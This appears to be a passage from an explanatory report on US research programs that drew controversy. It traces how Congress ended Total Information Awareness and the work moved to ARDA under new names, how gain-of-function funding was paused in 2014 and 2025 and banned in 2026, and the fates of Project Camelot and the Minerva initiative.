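In July the House passed a spending bill that largely repeated Wyden's conditions. It restricted deployment and transfer but not research, according to the Congressional Record's *Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2004* (2003). The Senate voted to cut off all funding.

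Privacy advocates and researchers had the same disagreement. Jim Harper, who ran a privacy website, said groups like his try to end government programs while they are small because they become too hard to stop later. The CRA opposed deployment until someone had solved the privacy and security problems, but wanted the research to continue because it might solve them. The tools were already close to real use, which supported Harper's argument, but his strategy works only if programs don't continue after Congress cancels them.

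The Policy Analysis Market then gave Wyden what he called an additional incentive to eliminate the office, and it ended Poindexter's career in government. Accounts differ on when Poindexter resigned because he left in stages. On July 30 an anonymous defense official disclosed that Poindexter had decided to leave, as The Washington Times (2003) reported the next day. His letter of resignation was dated August 12, and he left on August 29, according to CBS News' *Poindexter Quits Over Betting Flap*. August 12 is therefore the best date for the resignation.

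It is less clear whether Poindexter left voluntarily. Harris wrote that the Pentagon forced him out, but an official told the Los Angeles Times (2003) that Rumsfeld had not asked him to resign. Poindexter's letter, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Poindexter Quits His Job With a Final Shot*, said he had wanted to leave "for months now" and had stayed because Tether asked him to. Tether nearly lost his own job. He recalled that Newt Gingrich, the former House speaker, brought him a warning from Rumsfeld that he was "getting close".

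Poindexter hoped that his departure would help save the less controversial work, but Wyden and his colleague Byron Dorgan wanted his whole office closed. "I want to close the Poindexter umbrella," Wyden said, as quoted in *Senators Want Poindexter's Shop Closed* (2003). On September 24, House and Senate negotiators reported that they had accepted the Senate's cut, and the next day the Senate approved the bill 95 to 0. Because the bill covered $368 billion of defense spending, the vote is weak evidence of how many senators cared about the program.

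### What section 8131 forbade, and what it exempted

According to the text in the Congressional Record, the ban in section 8131 applied to money from "this or any other Act". It defined the program to include "any successor program" in any part of the federal government, as well as the individual components that DARPA had developed. The drafters had evidently foreseen that an agency might rename the work or move it elsewhere, either of which would have been illegal without an exemption.

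But the same sentence that imposed the ban also "hereby authorized" the intelligence tools described in the classified annex. The money came from the National Foreign Intelligence Program, the budget for the intelligence agencies. The public law showed that Congress was funding something that would otherwise have fallen under the ban, but only people with access to the annex could find out what it was.

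Section 8131 restricted only the "deployment or implementation" of the exempted tools, so agencies could develop and test them freely. Inside the United States, its limits protected only citizens. The Technology and Privacy Advisory Committee's *Safeguarding Privacy in the Fight Against Terrorism* (2004) notes that surveillance law usually protects "US persons", a category that also includes permanent residents. Section 8131 by itself would not have stopped an agency from using the tools on a permanent resident in the United States, although other laws might have.

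It was also unclear how long the protection would last. Government Executive reported that the bill killed the program permanently. But the section did not contain the word "hereafter" or other language that plainly extended it beyond the year, and the Associated Press described Wyden's restriction on using the tools against Americans as temporary.

### Which projects stayed at DARPA

The negotiators listed the only projects from the office that DARPA could keep. The table below compares that list with the fiscal 2003 funding request for each line of work, as given by the Congressional Research Service, and with DARPA's May 2003 list of programs that would raise serious privacy issues if applied to data on Americans.

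| Work | Request, fiscal 2003 | On DARPA's privacy list? | Could stay at DARPA? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total Information Awareness (combining the tools) | $10.0 million | Yes | No |
| Genisys, including privacy protection | $11.0 million | Yes | No |
| Evidence Extraction and Link Discovery | $14.0 million | Yes | No |
| Human Identification at a Distance | $14.5 million | Yes | No |
| Misinformation detection | $6.5 million | Yes | No |
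| Genoa and Genoa II | $7.0 million | No | No |
| Early detection of biological attacks | $13.5 million | No | Yes |
| Wargaming (two projects) | $22.5 million | No | Yes |
| Translation and speech | $35.5 million | No | Yes |

The projects that continued had caused little controversy, but they had accounted for $71.5 million of the $137.5 million request, or 52 percent. Fox News' *Pentagon Terror Surveillance Project Sharply Trimmed* nevertheless called them small.

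DARPA's privacy list predicts almost all of the outcomes, and no program on it stayed at DARPA. Genoa II was not on the list but still had to leave, probably because it produced collaboration tools, which the law names among the things that intelligence agencies could have. FutureMAP, the research program behind the market, was not on the list either, but DARPA had already cancelled it.

The split between the projects that ended and those that continued was not very principled. The project on biological attacks scanned private health records, along with signs such as school absences and orange juice sales. It survived, perhaps because it was designed to detect outbreaks rather than suspects. DARPA had named the biological attack project, one of the wargaming projects, and part of the translation work as pieces of Total Information Awareness, so the negotiators declared that none of them were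 components of the program for the purposes of the ban.

The privacy software was part of Genisys, so it was on the list of sensitive programs and was treated the same way as the database tools it was supposed to restrain.

### The Inspector General's audit

Ten weeks after the law passed, the Department of Defense Inspector General published *Terrorism Information Awareness Program* (2003), which found that DARPA should have carried out a privacy impact assessment, a study of how a new information system will collect and protect personal data. The auditors thought one was warranted because officials expected law enforcement agencies to use the system inside the United States. No rule required the assessment, since the legal requirement did not apply to intelligence systems, DARPA was using only intelligence data and invented data, and the White House had not yet issued guidance for such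 assessments.

They also criticized Aldridge's office for approving the program without making DARPA consult the department's experts on policy, privacy and law. The Pentagon set up two oversight boards only after Congress and the public started asking questions. None of the three main contracts for the system's architecture required any work on privacy, though a separate agreement included some.

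DARPA objected that it had not been building a system for domestic law enforcement, and that the auditors should have stated more clearly that no assessment was required. The first objection is hard to reconcile with what Aldridge had told the press. However, the auditors did not find that anyone had violated a privacy policy. They thought the technology could be valuable, and warned mainly that the Pentagon might pay for a system it could not use without expensive changes.

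An early assessment would have given DARPA something to show Congress in November 2002, but it probably would not have satisfied people who objected to the whole idea, or to Poindexter. The Pentagon's outside advisory committee called the program "a flawed effort to achieve worthwhile ends" and said that DARPA had "stumbled badly". David Jensen, one of the program's own researchers, said DARPA had done "a rotten job" of explaining the work.

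### Where the rest went

Congress left a very similar program in place. In September 2002 the Advanced Research and Development Activity (ARDA) had awarded $64 million in contracts for Novel Intelligence from Massive Data (NIMD). ARDA, which had offices at NSA headquarters and only eight technologists on staff, paid for research for the intelligence agencies. At least six of its contractors also worked for Poindexter, and it also sought software that could find warning signs in enormous collections of data, as Sniffen reported for the Associated Press in *Pentagon's terrorism research lives on at other agencies* (2004). ARDA said it had given its researchers no government or private data.

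ARDA publicly described NIMD on a website, and a few reporters had written about it. Secrecy News' *TIA Terminated, but NIMD Lives On* (2003) suggested that NIMD had escaped cancellation because it kept a low profile and had no polarizing figure like Poindexter in charge.

ARDA then also took over some of Poindexter's work. In September 2003, a Senate aide told reporters that the annex had transferred some of the program's money and tools, but would not say which ones or where. In February 2004, people with direct knowledge of the contracts told Sniffen that the surviving projects included some of the 18 under Evidence Extraction and Link Discovery, which was among the office's most contentious research.

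Harris published the names two years later, in National Journal's *TIA Lives On* (2006). Citing internal documents and anonymous intelligence sources, he reported that two of the most important pieces had gone to ARDA. One was the prototype that tied all the tools together. In December 2002, the consulting firm Hicks & Associates had won the $19 million contract to build it. After the law passed, Brian Sharkey, an executive there who had helped Poindexter conceive the program, emailed subcontractors that "a new sponsor has come forward". They would now call the work "Basketball". Another employee reminded the staff to refer to Total Information Awareness as terminated.

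The other piece, Genoa II, was renamed "Topsail". Poindexter was a keen sailor and a genoa is also a kind of sail, so the new name did little to hide the connection. A contractor received another $3.7 million for Topsail in October 2005, but by early 2006 the Air Force laboratory that managed the contracts had said it was cancelling the project for lack of funds. Basketball had funding until at least September 2004.

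Harris's evidence is strong. A public Pentagon document described Basketball in the same words as the original contract for the prototype, and the descriptions of Topsail and Genoa II matched almost as closely. In a passage that SourceWatch reproduces, Newsweek had also cited two officials who said the core of the program survived as Topsail.

The test network moved too. Harris wrote that ARDA renamed it and kept the same schedule of experiments, and that the NSA had at least 15 connections to it by December 2004. A Defense Intelligence Agency official called it the most successful attempt to get analysts from different agencies to work together on counterterrorism.

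### The loss of the privacy research

ARDA did not keep the privacy tools. Harris first wrote that ARDA might have dropped them or scaled them back. Later in 2006, he reported that it had ended the privacy research and given up on building audit trails, the permanent records that would have exposed misuse.

In Sniffen's *Privacy protecting programs killed* (2004), Lunt said that she had offered to adapt her software for NIMD, but ARDA told her that it didn't want to get into any area that Congress didn't want to fund. Latanya Sweeney of Carnegie Mellon University had developed privacy software for the project on biological attacks. She presented it to several agencies, which "came through with zero dollars". Congress had let that project continue, but this did not guarantee that its privacy work would survive.

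ARDA's explanation was a reasonable reading of section 8131, though it may also have been convenient. The ban covered the program's individual components and exempted tools for processing, analysis and collaboration. Software that hides information from analysts doesn't obviously fit the exemption. But Congress had said in that year's intelligence authorization law that agencies should develop privacy safeguards at the same time as the analytic tools. ARDA would not say whether it was funding any privacy research.

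The National Research Council's *Protecting Individual Privacy in the Struggle Against Terrorists* (2008) concluded that Congress had pushed this kind of data mining out of public view, blocked funding for privacy technology and weakened the debate about its limits. It quoted the legal scholar K. A. Taipale, who thought the victory for civil liberties was likely to prove "pyrrhic". Section 8131 placed its own limits on how agencies could use the tools, so the council overstated the case when it wrote that the move had freed the work from the earlier statutory restrictions.

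The privacy protections that were lost were also incomplete. The council found serious gaps in the designs. For example, protecting two databases separately does not protect people once someone merges them, and the researchers had published few details of how some of their methods would work in practice. DARPA had not planned to finish the software for detecting privacy violations until 2006. A promising attempt at a hard problem ended, while the government kept working on the tools that made the problem urgent.

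### Did anyone evade the law?

Steven Aftergood, who tracked government secrecy for the Federation of American Scientists, called the affair a "shell game". The new names and the instructions to contractors do look like an attempt to hide the work. The law also banned any successor program, and Basketball was clearly one.

Still, the agencies more likely followed the law as written. Congress publicly authorized and funded a program of this general kind. Senator Daniel Inouye defended the arrangement on the day of the vote, saying that the surviving classified programs had safeguards for civil liberties and were important to fighting terrorism overseas. Harris himself called the exemption a loophole and thought it covered Total Information Awareness. Moving the prototype and Genoa II was legal if the annex described them, whatever anyone called them, but may have broken the ban if the annex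 described something narrower. The public documents don't show which it described.

Wyden, one of the program's leading opponents, helped to pass the bill. He knew about the exemption and said at the time that it would not lead to spying on law-abiding Americans at home. More than two years later, at a hearing in February 2006, he asked the heads of the intelligence agencies whether Poindexter's projects were "going on somewhere else". John Negroponte, the director of national intelligence, and Robert Mueller, the director of the FBI, said they didn't know. Michael Hayden, who had run the NSA when the projects moved there, offered to answer in closed session, so Wyden got no public answer.

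Using the tools on Americans would have been more serious than moving them. By then the public knew the NSA had been monitoring some Americans' calls and emails without warrants, and Poindexter's former deputy, Robert Popp, told Harris the agency could plausibly have used tools like these for that purpose. He said that it had not done so as part of his research, but that he couldn't speak to what it did on its own. Harris found no document showing that it had done so.

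## Why has gain-of-function funding been stopped more than once?

The US government has twice stopped funding some gain-of-function research, in October 2014 and May 2025, and has never settled whether the benefits justify the risks. Both times the White House ordered a pause while officials wrote a new policy. The first pause ended in December 2017 with a policy that let researchers resume if a review group approved their project. The second was followed in July 2026 by a policy that banned the most dangerous work. The evidence about benefits changed little between the two policies, but the Covid-19 pandemic had drawn the public into the argument, and a critic of the research had taken charge of its main funder.

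That funder is the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency. Unlike Total Information Awareness, gain-of-function research has no office or director of its own. It is a set of methods that scientists use in many separate projects, so officials have to define it before they can stop it. Many of the disputes since 2011 have been about that definition.

### The avian flu studies and the researchers' moratorium

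The H5N1 strain of avian flu seldom spreads between people, but in the early 2000s it killed an estimated 60 percent of those known to have caught it. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025) compares this with one estimate of 1.1 percent for Covid-19 in the United States. In 2011, controversy began over two NIH-funded studies in which researchers had made H5N1 able to spread through the air between ferrets. Supporters said such work could show whether the virus might adapt to spread among people. Critics feared that the altered virus would escape, or that the published results would help someone misuse it.

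Flu researchers responded by pausing this work for about a year, as Akst recounts in *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research*. Because the pause was voluntary, no agency had to cut off a grant, and the researchers could decide when to resume.

Meanwhile, officials wrote rules, which the federal health department's preparedness office lists in its *History of Research Oversight Policies*. In March 2012, the government began regularly reviewing the research it funded on 15 agents and toxins for work that someone could misuse. In February 2013, the health department added a special review for proposals likely to produce H5N1 viruses that spread through the air among mammals, so the most controversial kind of experiment already had its own approval process by 2014.

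### The pause of October 2014

In 2014, federal laboratories mishandled anthrax and avian flu, as Steenhuysen reported in *U.S. lifts funding ban on studies that enhance dangerous germs* (2017). The Congressional Research Service describes these accidents as unrelated to the H5N1 studies. But they happened at high-security laboratories, including some at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and staff who mishandled anthrax could presumably also lose control of a virus made more dangerous. ASPR confirmed in its questions and answers about the pause that the accidents had led the government to reassess the risks and benefits.

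The White House announced the pause on October 17, effective immediately. The government had published a policy on how universities and other institutions should supervise this kind of research only 23 days earlier, and nobody had had time to try the policy out.

The pause covered influenza viruses and the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS, two severe respiratory diseases. Agencies would give no new money to projects they could reasonably expect to make one of these viruses more harmful to mammals or more transmissible among them through the air. According to NIH's *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects*, scientists could still study naturally occurring viruses unless they expected the tests to have the same effect. The head of a funding agency could also exempt research that was urgently necessary for public health or national security. The government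 asked scientists who already had funding to pause this work voluntarily.

The U.S. government announced that the pause would last until "a robust and broad deliberative process" led to a new policy. It gave no deadline, and it could meet this condition by finishing its review and adopting any new policy, without anyone having to show that the research was safe.

The count of affected projects changed over time. According to the Congressional Research Service, NIH's infectious disease institute sent 18 letters to 14 institutions, asking the scientists to assess whether the pause applied to them. Later accounts, including Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*, gave a total of 21. NIH had described the 18 as an initial list, so it probably added a few.

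Not all of the paused studies stayed on hold. At a meeting of the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the government, an official said that the pause had not been meant to cover some of the work and that all the original recipients had since received letters of clarification (minutes, NSABB 2014). By December 2017, officials had only a handful of the halted flu and MERS studies left to decide on, according to *NIH lifts 3-year ban on funding risky virus studies*, a report reproduced by the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Presumably, NIH had exempted many of the others, or the scientists had changed or finished them.

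### What the pause did to research

Some scientists described the letters as "cease-and-desist" orders, KPBS (2014) reported. One of the halted projects was an attempt to develop a small-animal model for MERS, which had recently emerged in the Middle East. Scientists had no rodents in which to test drugs or other treatments for the disease. Kanta Subbarao, a biologist at NIH's infectious disease institute, had developed a model for SARS by creating a form of the virus that made mice sicker, and she wanted to do the same for MERS.

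Her case shows how much depended on the wording. The pause covered her work because a virus that makes mice sicker is more harmful to a mammal, though not necessarily to people. The officials who wrote the definition were worried about a human pandemic, but their definition stopped work on treatments for a disease that was already killing people.

Two avian flu projects lost more time. NIH had funded both after they passed scientific review in 2013. According to ASPR's *Research Reviews*, NIH redirected their money to other research within the same awards when the pause began, and did not release funds for the original experiments until 2019.

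During the pause, Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, who had led one of the two H5N1 studies, studied avian flu's adaptation to mammals without using live virus. In *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance*, published by the University of Minnesota news service CIDRAP, he said that his team would now propose testing how the changes it had found affected the virus's replication. This safer method had answered part of his question but, in his view, not all of it. Paul Duprex, a microbiologist at Boston University, welcomed some clarity after watching colleagues' work sit in limbo.

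These accounts are good evidence of delay but weak evidence of any harm it caused, because nobody knows whether the stalled experiments would have led to a treatment or a better vaccine.

### How the 2017 framework worked

The review that followed was long and mostly public. The biosecurity board commissioned a paper on ethics and a risk-benefit assessment of about 1,000 pages, and the National Academies held two symposia. In its final recommendations in 2016, the board proposed extra oversight only for the small subset of the research that could produce a highly transmissible and highly virulent pathogen.

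The White House turned this advice into guidance in January 2017, in the last days of the Obama administration. Any department that set up a suitable review could lift its own pause. Only the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which oversees NIH, ever did so. HHS published a six-page framework on December 19, 2017, and NIH lifted the pause the same day, after three years and two months.

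Under the framework, a proposal first had to pass NIH's ordinary scientific review. If NIH expected the work to create, transfer or use an enhanced pathogen that might cause a pandemic, it referred the proposal to a group at the department. The group applied eight criteria, including that the potential benefits justified the risks, that the laboratory could work safely and respond quickly to an accident, and that no less risky method would be equally effective. The group then advised NIH, which could fund the project, attach conditions or refuse.

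Marc Lipsitch, a Harvard epidemiologist who had argued for stricter evaluation, called the framework a small step forward but doubted the rule about safer methods, because a scientist could always meet it by asking a narrow enough question. For example, only the dangerous experiment can show with certainty whether one particular strain can easily become transmissible, even if the answer is not very useful because every natural strain is different. Tom Inglesby of Johns Hopkins objected that the framework exempted surveillance work such as collecting and sequencing viruses, and said he would have liked to see it working before the pause ended.

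The group reviewed only four projects from 2017 to 2024. It first approved, with changes, the two avian flu projects that had been waiting since 2014. NIH referred a third project in 2019 and a fourth in 2024, and the group found the enhanced-pathogen work in both unacceptable as proposed. NIH funded the rest of the 2019 project but no part of the 2024 project.

The review group turned down half of the proposals it saw, but it could review only what NIH sent it, and NIH also wanted to fund the research. NIH made four referrals in seven years. American scientists may have proposed very little work of this kind, or NIH may have read the definition narrowly, and outsiders had trouble telling which. In 2023 the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, recommended that HHS adopt standard terms for deciding which proposals to refer and tell the public more about who the reviewers were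 and how they applied the criteria. HHS neither agreed nor disagreed, and by December 2025 it had not acted on either recommendation, according to GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026).

### What the dispute over the pandemic's origin changed

The framework might have remained a matter for specialists if Covid-19 had not first appeared in Wuhan, where a laboratory studied bat coronaviruses. NIH had funded some of that laboratory's work through the American organization EcoHealth Alliance. In one experiment published in 2016, researchers combined parts of different coronaviruses and found that the resulting viruses could infect human cells.

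The experiment took place while the 2014 pause was supposed to cover SARS viruses. Critics argued that the pause should have applied to it and that HHS should later have reviewed the project under the 2017 framework. Others replied that the original virus could already infect human cells, so the researchers had not made it more transmissible. NIH reportedly concluded that the project did not meet the criteria for either the pause or the review. Whether NIH applied the rules correctly is a separate question from where the pandemic came from.

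The origin of the COVID-19 virus remains in dispute. In December 2024, the Republican majority on a House subcommittee concluded that the virus had probably emerged through a laboratory or research-related accident. The Democratic minority said that both a natural origin and an accident were still plausible.

The suspicion had political effects even without proof. In 2014 a pandemic caused by a lab escape was a scenario in a risk assessment, but after 2020 many people believed it had happened. A bill introduced in Congress in February 2025 would deny federal research grants to any institution that did certain gain-of-function work, even with other money. Two more bills, introduced in March, would set up an independent board to approve funding for high-risk research. Scientists who defended NIH's review process now also had to defend its decision about the Wuhan project, which meant arguing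 again about the definition of gain-of-function.

### The 2024 policy and the 2025 suspensions

The Biden administration responded by increasing oversight. Its 2024 policy combined the rules on research open to misuse with those on enhanced pandemic pathogens. According to an NIH notice, the policy extended the misuse rules from a short list of agents to a much longer one, including most agents that require high-containment laboratories. It was due to take effect in May 2025.

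President Trump signed Executive Order 14292 on May 5, 2025, directing officials to replace or revise the 2024 policy within 120 days and to suspend federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" at least until then. The order's definition, reproduced in the University of Minnesota's *Dangerous Gain of Function (dGOF)*, covered research on any infectious agent or toxin that could have significant consequences for society and that sought or achieved one of seven outcomes, such as making the agent more harmful or changing which hosts it could infect. Unlike the 2014 pause, which named three groups of viruses, the new one named no specific groups, so a scientist working on any pathogen had to consider whether it applied.

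Within two days, NIH announced that it would refuse new applications for such research. Under its June 18 *Implementation Update* (2025), which the University of Maine quotes, NIH would terminate projects run by foreign entities in "countries of concern" or in countries without adequate oversight, and suspend all others that met the definition. It also required all NIH award holders to check their own research, including unfunded collaborations. The University of Minnesota warned its scientists that there was no clear guidance on how to show that a project fell outside the definition.

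Critics of the research were dissatisfied too. The 120 days ran out at the start of September 2025 without a new policy, and Reason (2025) reported signs that NIH was still funding risky work on viruses. The administration dated its policy July 20, 2026, more than ten months late, and released it eight days later.

### What the July 2026 policy prohibits

The U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) divides research into categories and sets a funding rule for each:

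| Research | Federal funding |
|---|---|
| Dangerous gain-of-function research | Prohibited |
| Potential dangerous gain-of-function research | Allowed after an independent board checks that it does not meet the definition above |
| Research in a country of concern, or abroad by an institution or person of concern | Prohibited |
| Other risky research in countries with inadequate oversight | Allowed after an assessment of the threat and of the institution's own oversight |

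The drafters kept the order's seven outcomes but widened the definition to include research with a "substantial risk" of producing one of them, even if nobody intends it, and to count harm to animals and plants as well as people. The outcomes are greater harm, weaker immunity or vaccine protection, resistance to treatment or detection, greater stability or transmissibility, a changed host range, greater susceptibility in a host population, and the recreation of an eradicated or extinct agent. To count as dangerous, the work must also be able to cause "significant negative societal consequences", such as a surge in hospital admissions or the loss of trade in an important farm product.

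A single review board will serve the whole government. It will have about 90 days to assess a project, or 30 in an expedited review, which agency heads can request in a declared emergency or when the work is critical to national security. The board may also audit up to a quarter of scientists' declarations that their work is not covered. Its task is narrower than that of the 2017 group, which could approve creating an enhanced pathogen if the benefits justified it. The new board can recommend a project only with enough changes and safeguards to keep it from becoming dangerous gain-of-function research.

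A scientist who thinks a project may have gone beyond what the rules allow must stop work at once and report it within 24 hours. If the scientist fails to recognize and report a violation, both the scientist and the institution can lose their current funding and become ineligible for federal life sciences money for up to five years. Award terms must also describe compliance as material to the government's decision to pay, a phrase from the False Claims Act, under which the government can sue people who obtain its money by deception.

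The policy does not prohibit the development of essential medical products, including countermeasures against biological weapons. It also exempts purely computational research, even the design of new biological agents, unless a country or entity of concern is involved. The policy bans only federal funding. An institution that takes federal life sciences money may still do dangerous research with other money, but it must report that research. The drafters acknowledge that stopping such research everywhere would take a new law. Gryphon Scientific, a consulting firm, estimated in 2023 that a quarter of American research on human pathogens took place in the private sector.

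### Have the agencies carried it out?

The agencies had not fully carried out the policy by early December 2026, and NIH appears to have missed the main deadline. The policy gave them 90 days, until October 18, to establish the review board. In early December, ASPR was still promising further details about the board on its research review web page and said only that a federally funded research center would administer it.

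Guidance for research institutions was due by November 17, according to the University of Nebraska–Lincoln's *Federal policy updates for life sciences researchers*. A week later, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate* still listed the policy among future regulatory changes and advised institutions to keep watching for guidance. It also listed NIH's November 13 guidance on a separate policy for screening synthetic DNA orders.

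NIH may argue that it has more time, because the policy is inconsistent. One passage gives agencies 120 days to issue guidance to institutions, and another gives them 180 days, until mid-January 2027, to issue agency-specific guidance. Either delay affects the scientists whose work NIH stopped in 2025, because NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) says the flagged projects will stay paused until the guidance and the review board both exist. No one can decide which projects the ban covers until then. The president had tied the halt to a 120-day deadline, but it had lasted 19 months.

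NIH has also restricted related work. In October 2026 it revived a network that studies emerging diseases but banned it from looking for new viruses in wildlife. Another agency's program, DEEP VZN, had also been meant to find such viruses. Researchers said the ban conflicted with the network's mission, according to SEJ's *NIH Revives Network To Study Emerging Diseases, But With New Restrictions* (2026).

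### Do the risks outweigh the benefits?

When Trump signed the order, NIH director Jay Bhattacharya said that gain-of-function research "does not protect us from pandemics" and could cause one through an accidental leak. He said the public could now refuse that risk. Many biosecurity experts make a more limited argument. An escaped virus could harm people worldwide who never agreed to the experiment, so they think scientists should enhance a potential pandemic pathogen only if no safer method would bring the same benefit. They point to alternatives such as universal vaccines, broad antiviral drugs and computer modeling.

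Defenders of gain-of-function research answer that viruses mutate anyway. If scientists know which changes make a flu strain dangerous, they can watch for those changes in nature and choose which vaccines to stockpile. Defenders also hope to develop drugs that work against whole families of viruses.

The Government Accountability Office found broad agreement that this research could be dangerous, but not on how far it had directly led to vaccines or treatments, though it had advanced knowledge of how pathogens infect people and spread. The lack of agreement about benefits weakens the case for the research less than it may seem to, because the auditors' search of the literature from 2019 to 2024 found only 11 relevant publications, seven of which were commentaries. The probability of an accident is also poorly known, because nobody collects all reports of laboratory accidents in one place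 and some accidents never become known outside the institution.

Because so little is known about the risks or the benefits, much depends on who has the burden of proof. Putting it on the scientists seems reasonable when an experiment could produce a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic. This is harder to justify when the definition covers much more than such experiments, and most of the scientific societies' complaints are about how broad it is.

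ASM, formerly the American Society for Microbiology, objected that the 2026 policy defines several categories of research so broadly that stopping them would impede the country's response to infectious diseases. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP that the government should invest in safe facilities and training instead (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*). Some people who want tighter regulation also fear that the policy's vague wording will make it harder to know what the government will support, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026).

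Researchers testing a new antibiotic often check how readily bacteria become resistant to it, which can mean producing resistant bacteria. Resistance to treatment is one of the policy's seven outcomes. Whether the government may fund the test then depends on whether those bacteria "could" have significant consequences for society and whether the risk is "substantial", which the policy does not define. A footnote requires reviewers to weigh the value of new medical countermeasures against the harm, but gives no method for doing so. Because the penalty for misjudging this is a five-year loss of funding, a cautious university may abandon work that the government never meant to ban.

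The older approach, a list of named pathogens, was easy to follow but left out anything its drafters had not thought of. Cobb explains in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (2026) that the 2026 drafters deliberately replaced the list with a judgment about risk. The overdue guidance could still remove much of the uncertainty by giving examples of permitted and prohibited work.

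### Why did one pause end in resumption and the other in a ban?

Officials began the 2014 review to determine which studies "should go forward and under what conditions", so they expected some to continue. When the 2025 review began, that year's order had already labelled the research dangerous, and officials had only to decide how to restrict it.

Different people also ran the two reviews. For the first, an advisory board consulted scientists, ethicists and critics in public for well over a year. Francis Collins, then director of NIH, praised the resulting policy for letting "vital research" proceed. In 2025 the president gave the job to the White House science office and the national security adviser, working with the funding agencies. By then NIH's director, Bhattacharya, thought the research should stop. He had promised strong oversight at his confirmation hearing, and in NIH's *Release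 of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) he presented the 2026 policy as fulfilling that promise.

The pandemic helps explain why an administration would want a ban, whatever the virus's origin. It showed how much damage a new respiratory virus can do, which makes a laboratory accident look worse but also makes preparation look more valuable. This mostly helped the critics, perhaps because people can picture a leak more easily than an outbreak that research prevented.

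NIH and HHS had also done little to build confidence in the 2017 framework. They reviewed very few projects, ignored advice to be more open about the process, and never sent the most disputed project through it. A better public record would have given defenders of the research some evidence that review worked. It might not have saved the framework, though, since it probably would not have reassured people who believe a laboratory caused the pandemic.

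The two outcomes differ less in practice than they seem to. After the government lifted the first pause, its reviewers approved only two projects to enhance potential pandemic pathogens, and NIH's support for both ended years ago. Under the 2026 policy, some work that NIH has suspended may resume after the board reviews it. The policy changes more for scientists whose work the 2017 framework did not cover, because they must now show that the ban does not apply to them.

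The ban may not last either. It is an executive policy, like the four policies it replaced, and the White House science office must review it at least every four years. A later president could loosen it without asking Congress.

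## What happened to other controversial research programs?

Other American programs on similar subjects had very different outcomes. The Pentagon cancelled a study of revolutions in 1965 after an outcry in Chile, but from 2008 it funded social science on some of the same questions for 17 years. The intelligence agencies funded a forecasting project that used the same kind of mathematics as the Policy Analysis Market, and then funded a larger successor. Comparing programs on the same subject helps show whether the research itself led to cancellation, although any two programs differ in more than one way.

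### Project Camelot and the Minerva initiative

Project Camelot was an Army-funded attempt to predict revolutions, which the Special Operations Research Office (SORO) at American University in Washington was to carry out. According to *Counterinsurgency on Contract* (Rohde, 2007), the planners wanted a model that would show when and how a society was likely to turn violent, along with tested advice on how to prevent it. They expected to spend four to six million dollars over three or four years. Admirers compared the project to the Manhattan Project, as Poindexter later did with his own program.

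The researchers planned to build a model from existing theories of revolution and test it against 21 internal conflicts since 1940, from a revolution in Argentina to a coup in Turkey. They would then study five countries that seemed at risk, and finally test the model's predictions in a single country. By February 1965 they had five likely candidates, all in Latin America, but Chile was not one of them.

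The trouble nevertheless began in Chile. Hugo Nutini, an anthropologist at the University of Pittsburgh, had arranged with SORO to look into possible research there while traveling on other business. He told Chilean scholars that the National Science Foundation was paying for the study. Johan Galtung, a sociologist teaching in Chile, told them that the sponsor was the Army. He had recently turned down an invitation to join the project and had a document that named the Army as its sponsor. Newspapers on the left and the right called the study a Pentagon plot, and a committee of Chile's lower house announced an investigation.

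The US ambassador, Ralph Dungan, had known nothing about Nutini's visit, and on June 14 he sent an angry cable to Washington. For two weeks the State and Defense Departments blamed each other in private. Then someone, almost certainly at the State Department, leaked the dispute to the press, and Senator Eugene McCarthy called for an inquiry. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara cancelled Camelot on the morning of July 8, a few hours before a congressional inquiry was due to begin and before the researchers had collected any data.

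Rohde thinks the Camelot crisis had more to do with rivalry between the Pentagon and the State Department than with whether scholars should work for the military, which historians have often treated as the central issue. The Pentagon had more than $20 million for social research in 1965, while the State Department's intelligence bureau had $125,000, and State officials resented the military's growing role in foreign policy. Some of Rohde's evidence comes from Defense officials, who had good reason to blame State. But the deputy director of State's intelligence bureau also wrote to a colleague that the uproar let the department act against a "danger we suspected but were unable to prove".

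The State Department had already dealt with one sensitive part of the project more quietly. In May it asked the Army to leave French-Canadian separatism out of Camelot because Canadians would resent the interference. The Army agreed on June 8, and the rest of the planning continued.

The State Department got part of what it wanted. In his *Letter to the Secretary of State on Social Science Research*, President Johnson (1965) asked it to set up a review of government-sponsored research abroad, to block any study the secretary thought would harm foreign relations. The new review council refused only six of the 284 projects it considered in its first two years, but in the first year it attached extra conditions to 40 percent of projects, usually more secrecy or closer coordination with embassies.

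Most of the research continued. The day after the cancellation, the Army gave SORO a new assignment called "Measurement of Predisposing Factors for Communist Inspired Insurgency" and told it to divide the work into small, separate studies. Officials advised the researchers to avoid catchy project names and write in plain English. The individual studies could be public, but the researchers could no longer publish how they fitted together.

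The Senate also cut $1.1 million from the defense spending bill because of the affair, according to UPI's *'Project Camelot' Fizzle Brings Cut in Army Funds* (1965), and as many as 50 people at SORO faced layoffs. The Pentagon's wider program recovered quickly, and by fiscal 1968 it had $27 million for research on foreign areas. The Mansfield Amendments of 1969 and 1973 led to a larger retreat by requiring the Pentagon's basic research to have a direct or apparent relation to a military function. In *Save the Minerva Research Initiative*, Evans (2025) says much of the work then moved to the National Science Foundation, which did not get enough extra money to keep it going.

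The Pentagon returned to this field in 2008, when Defense Secretary Robert Gates launched Minerva to pay university researchers for unclassified social science related to national security. He thought the military had made too many mistakes because it did not understand the countries it was dealing with. Minerva started with $50 million over five years and was receiving $20 million to $22 million a year by 2020, according to Foundation for Freedom Online's *Former Pentagon Minerva Initiative Researcher Compares Conservative Narratives to Foreign Propaganda*. The foundation is hostile to the program, but it took the later figure from a review by the National Academies.

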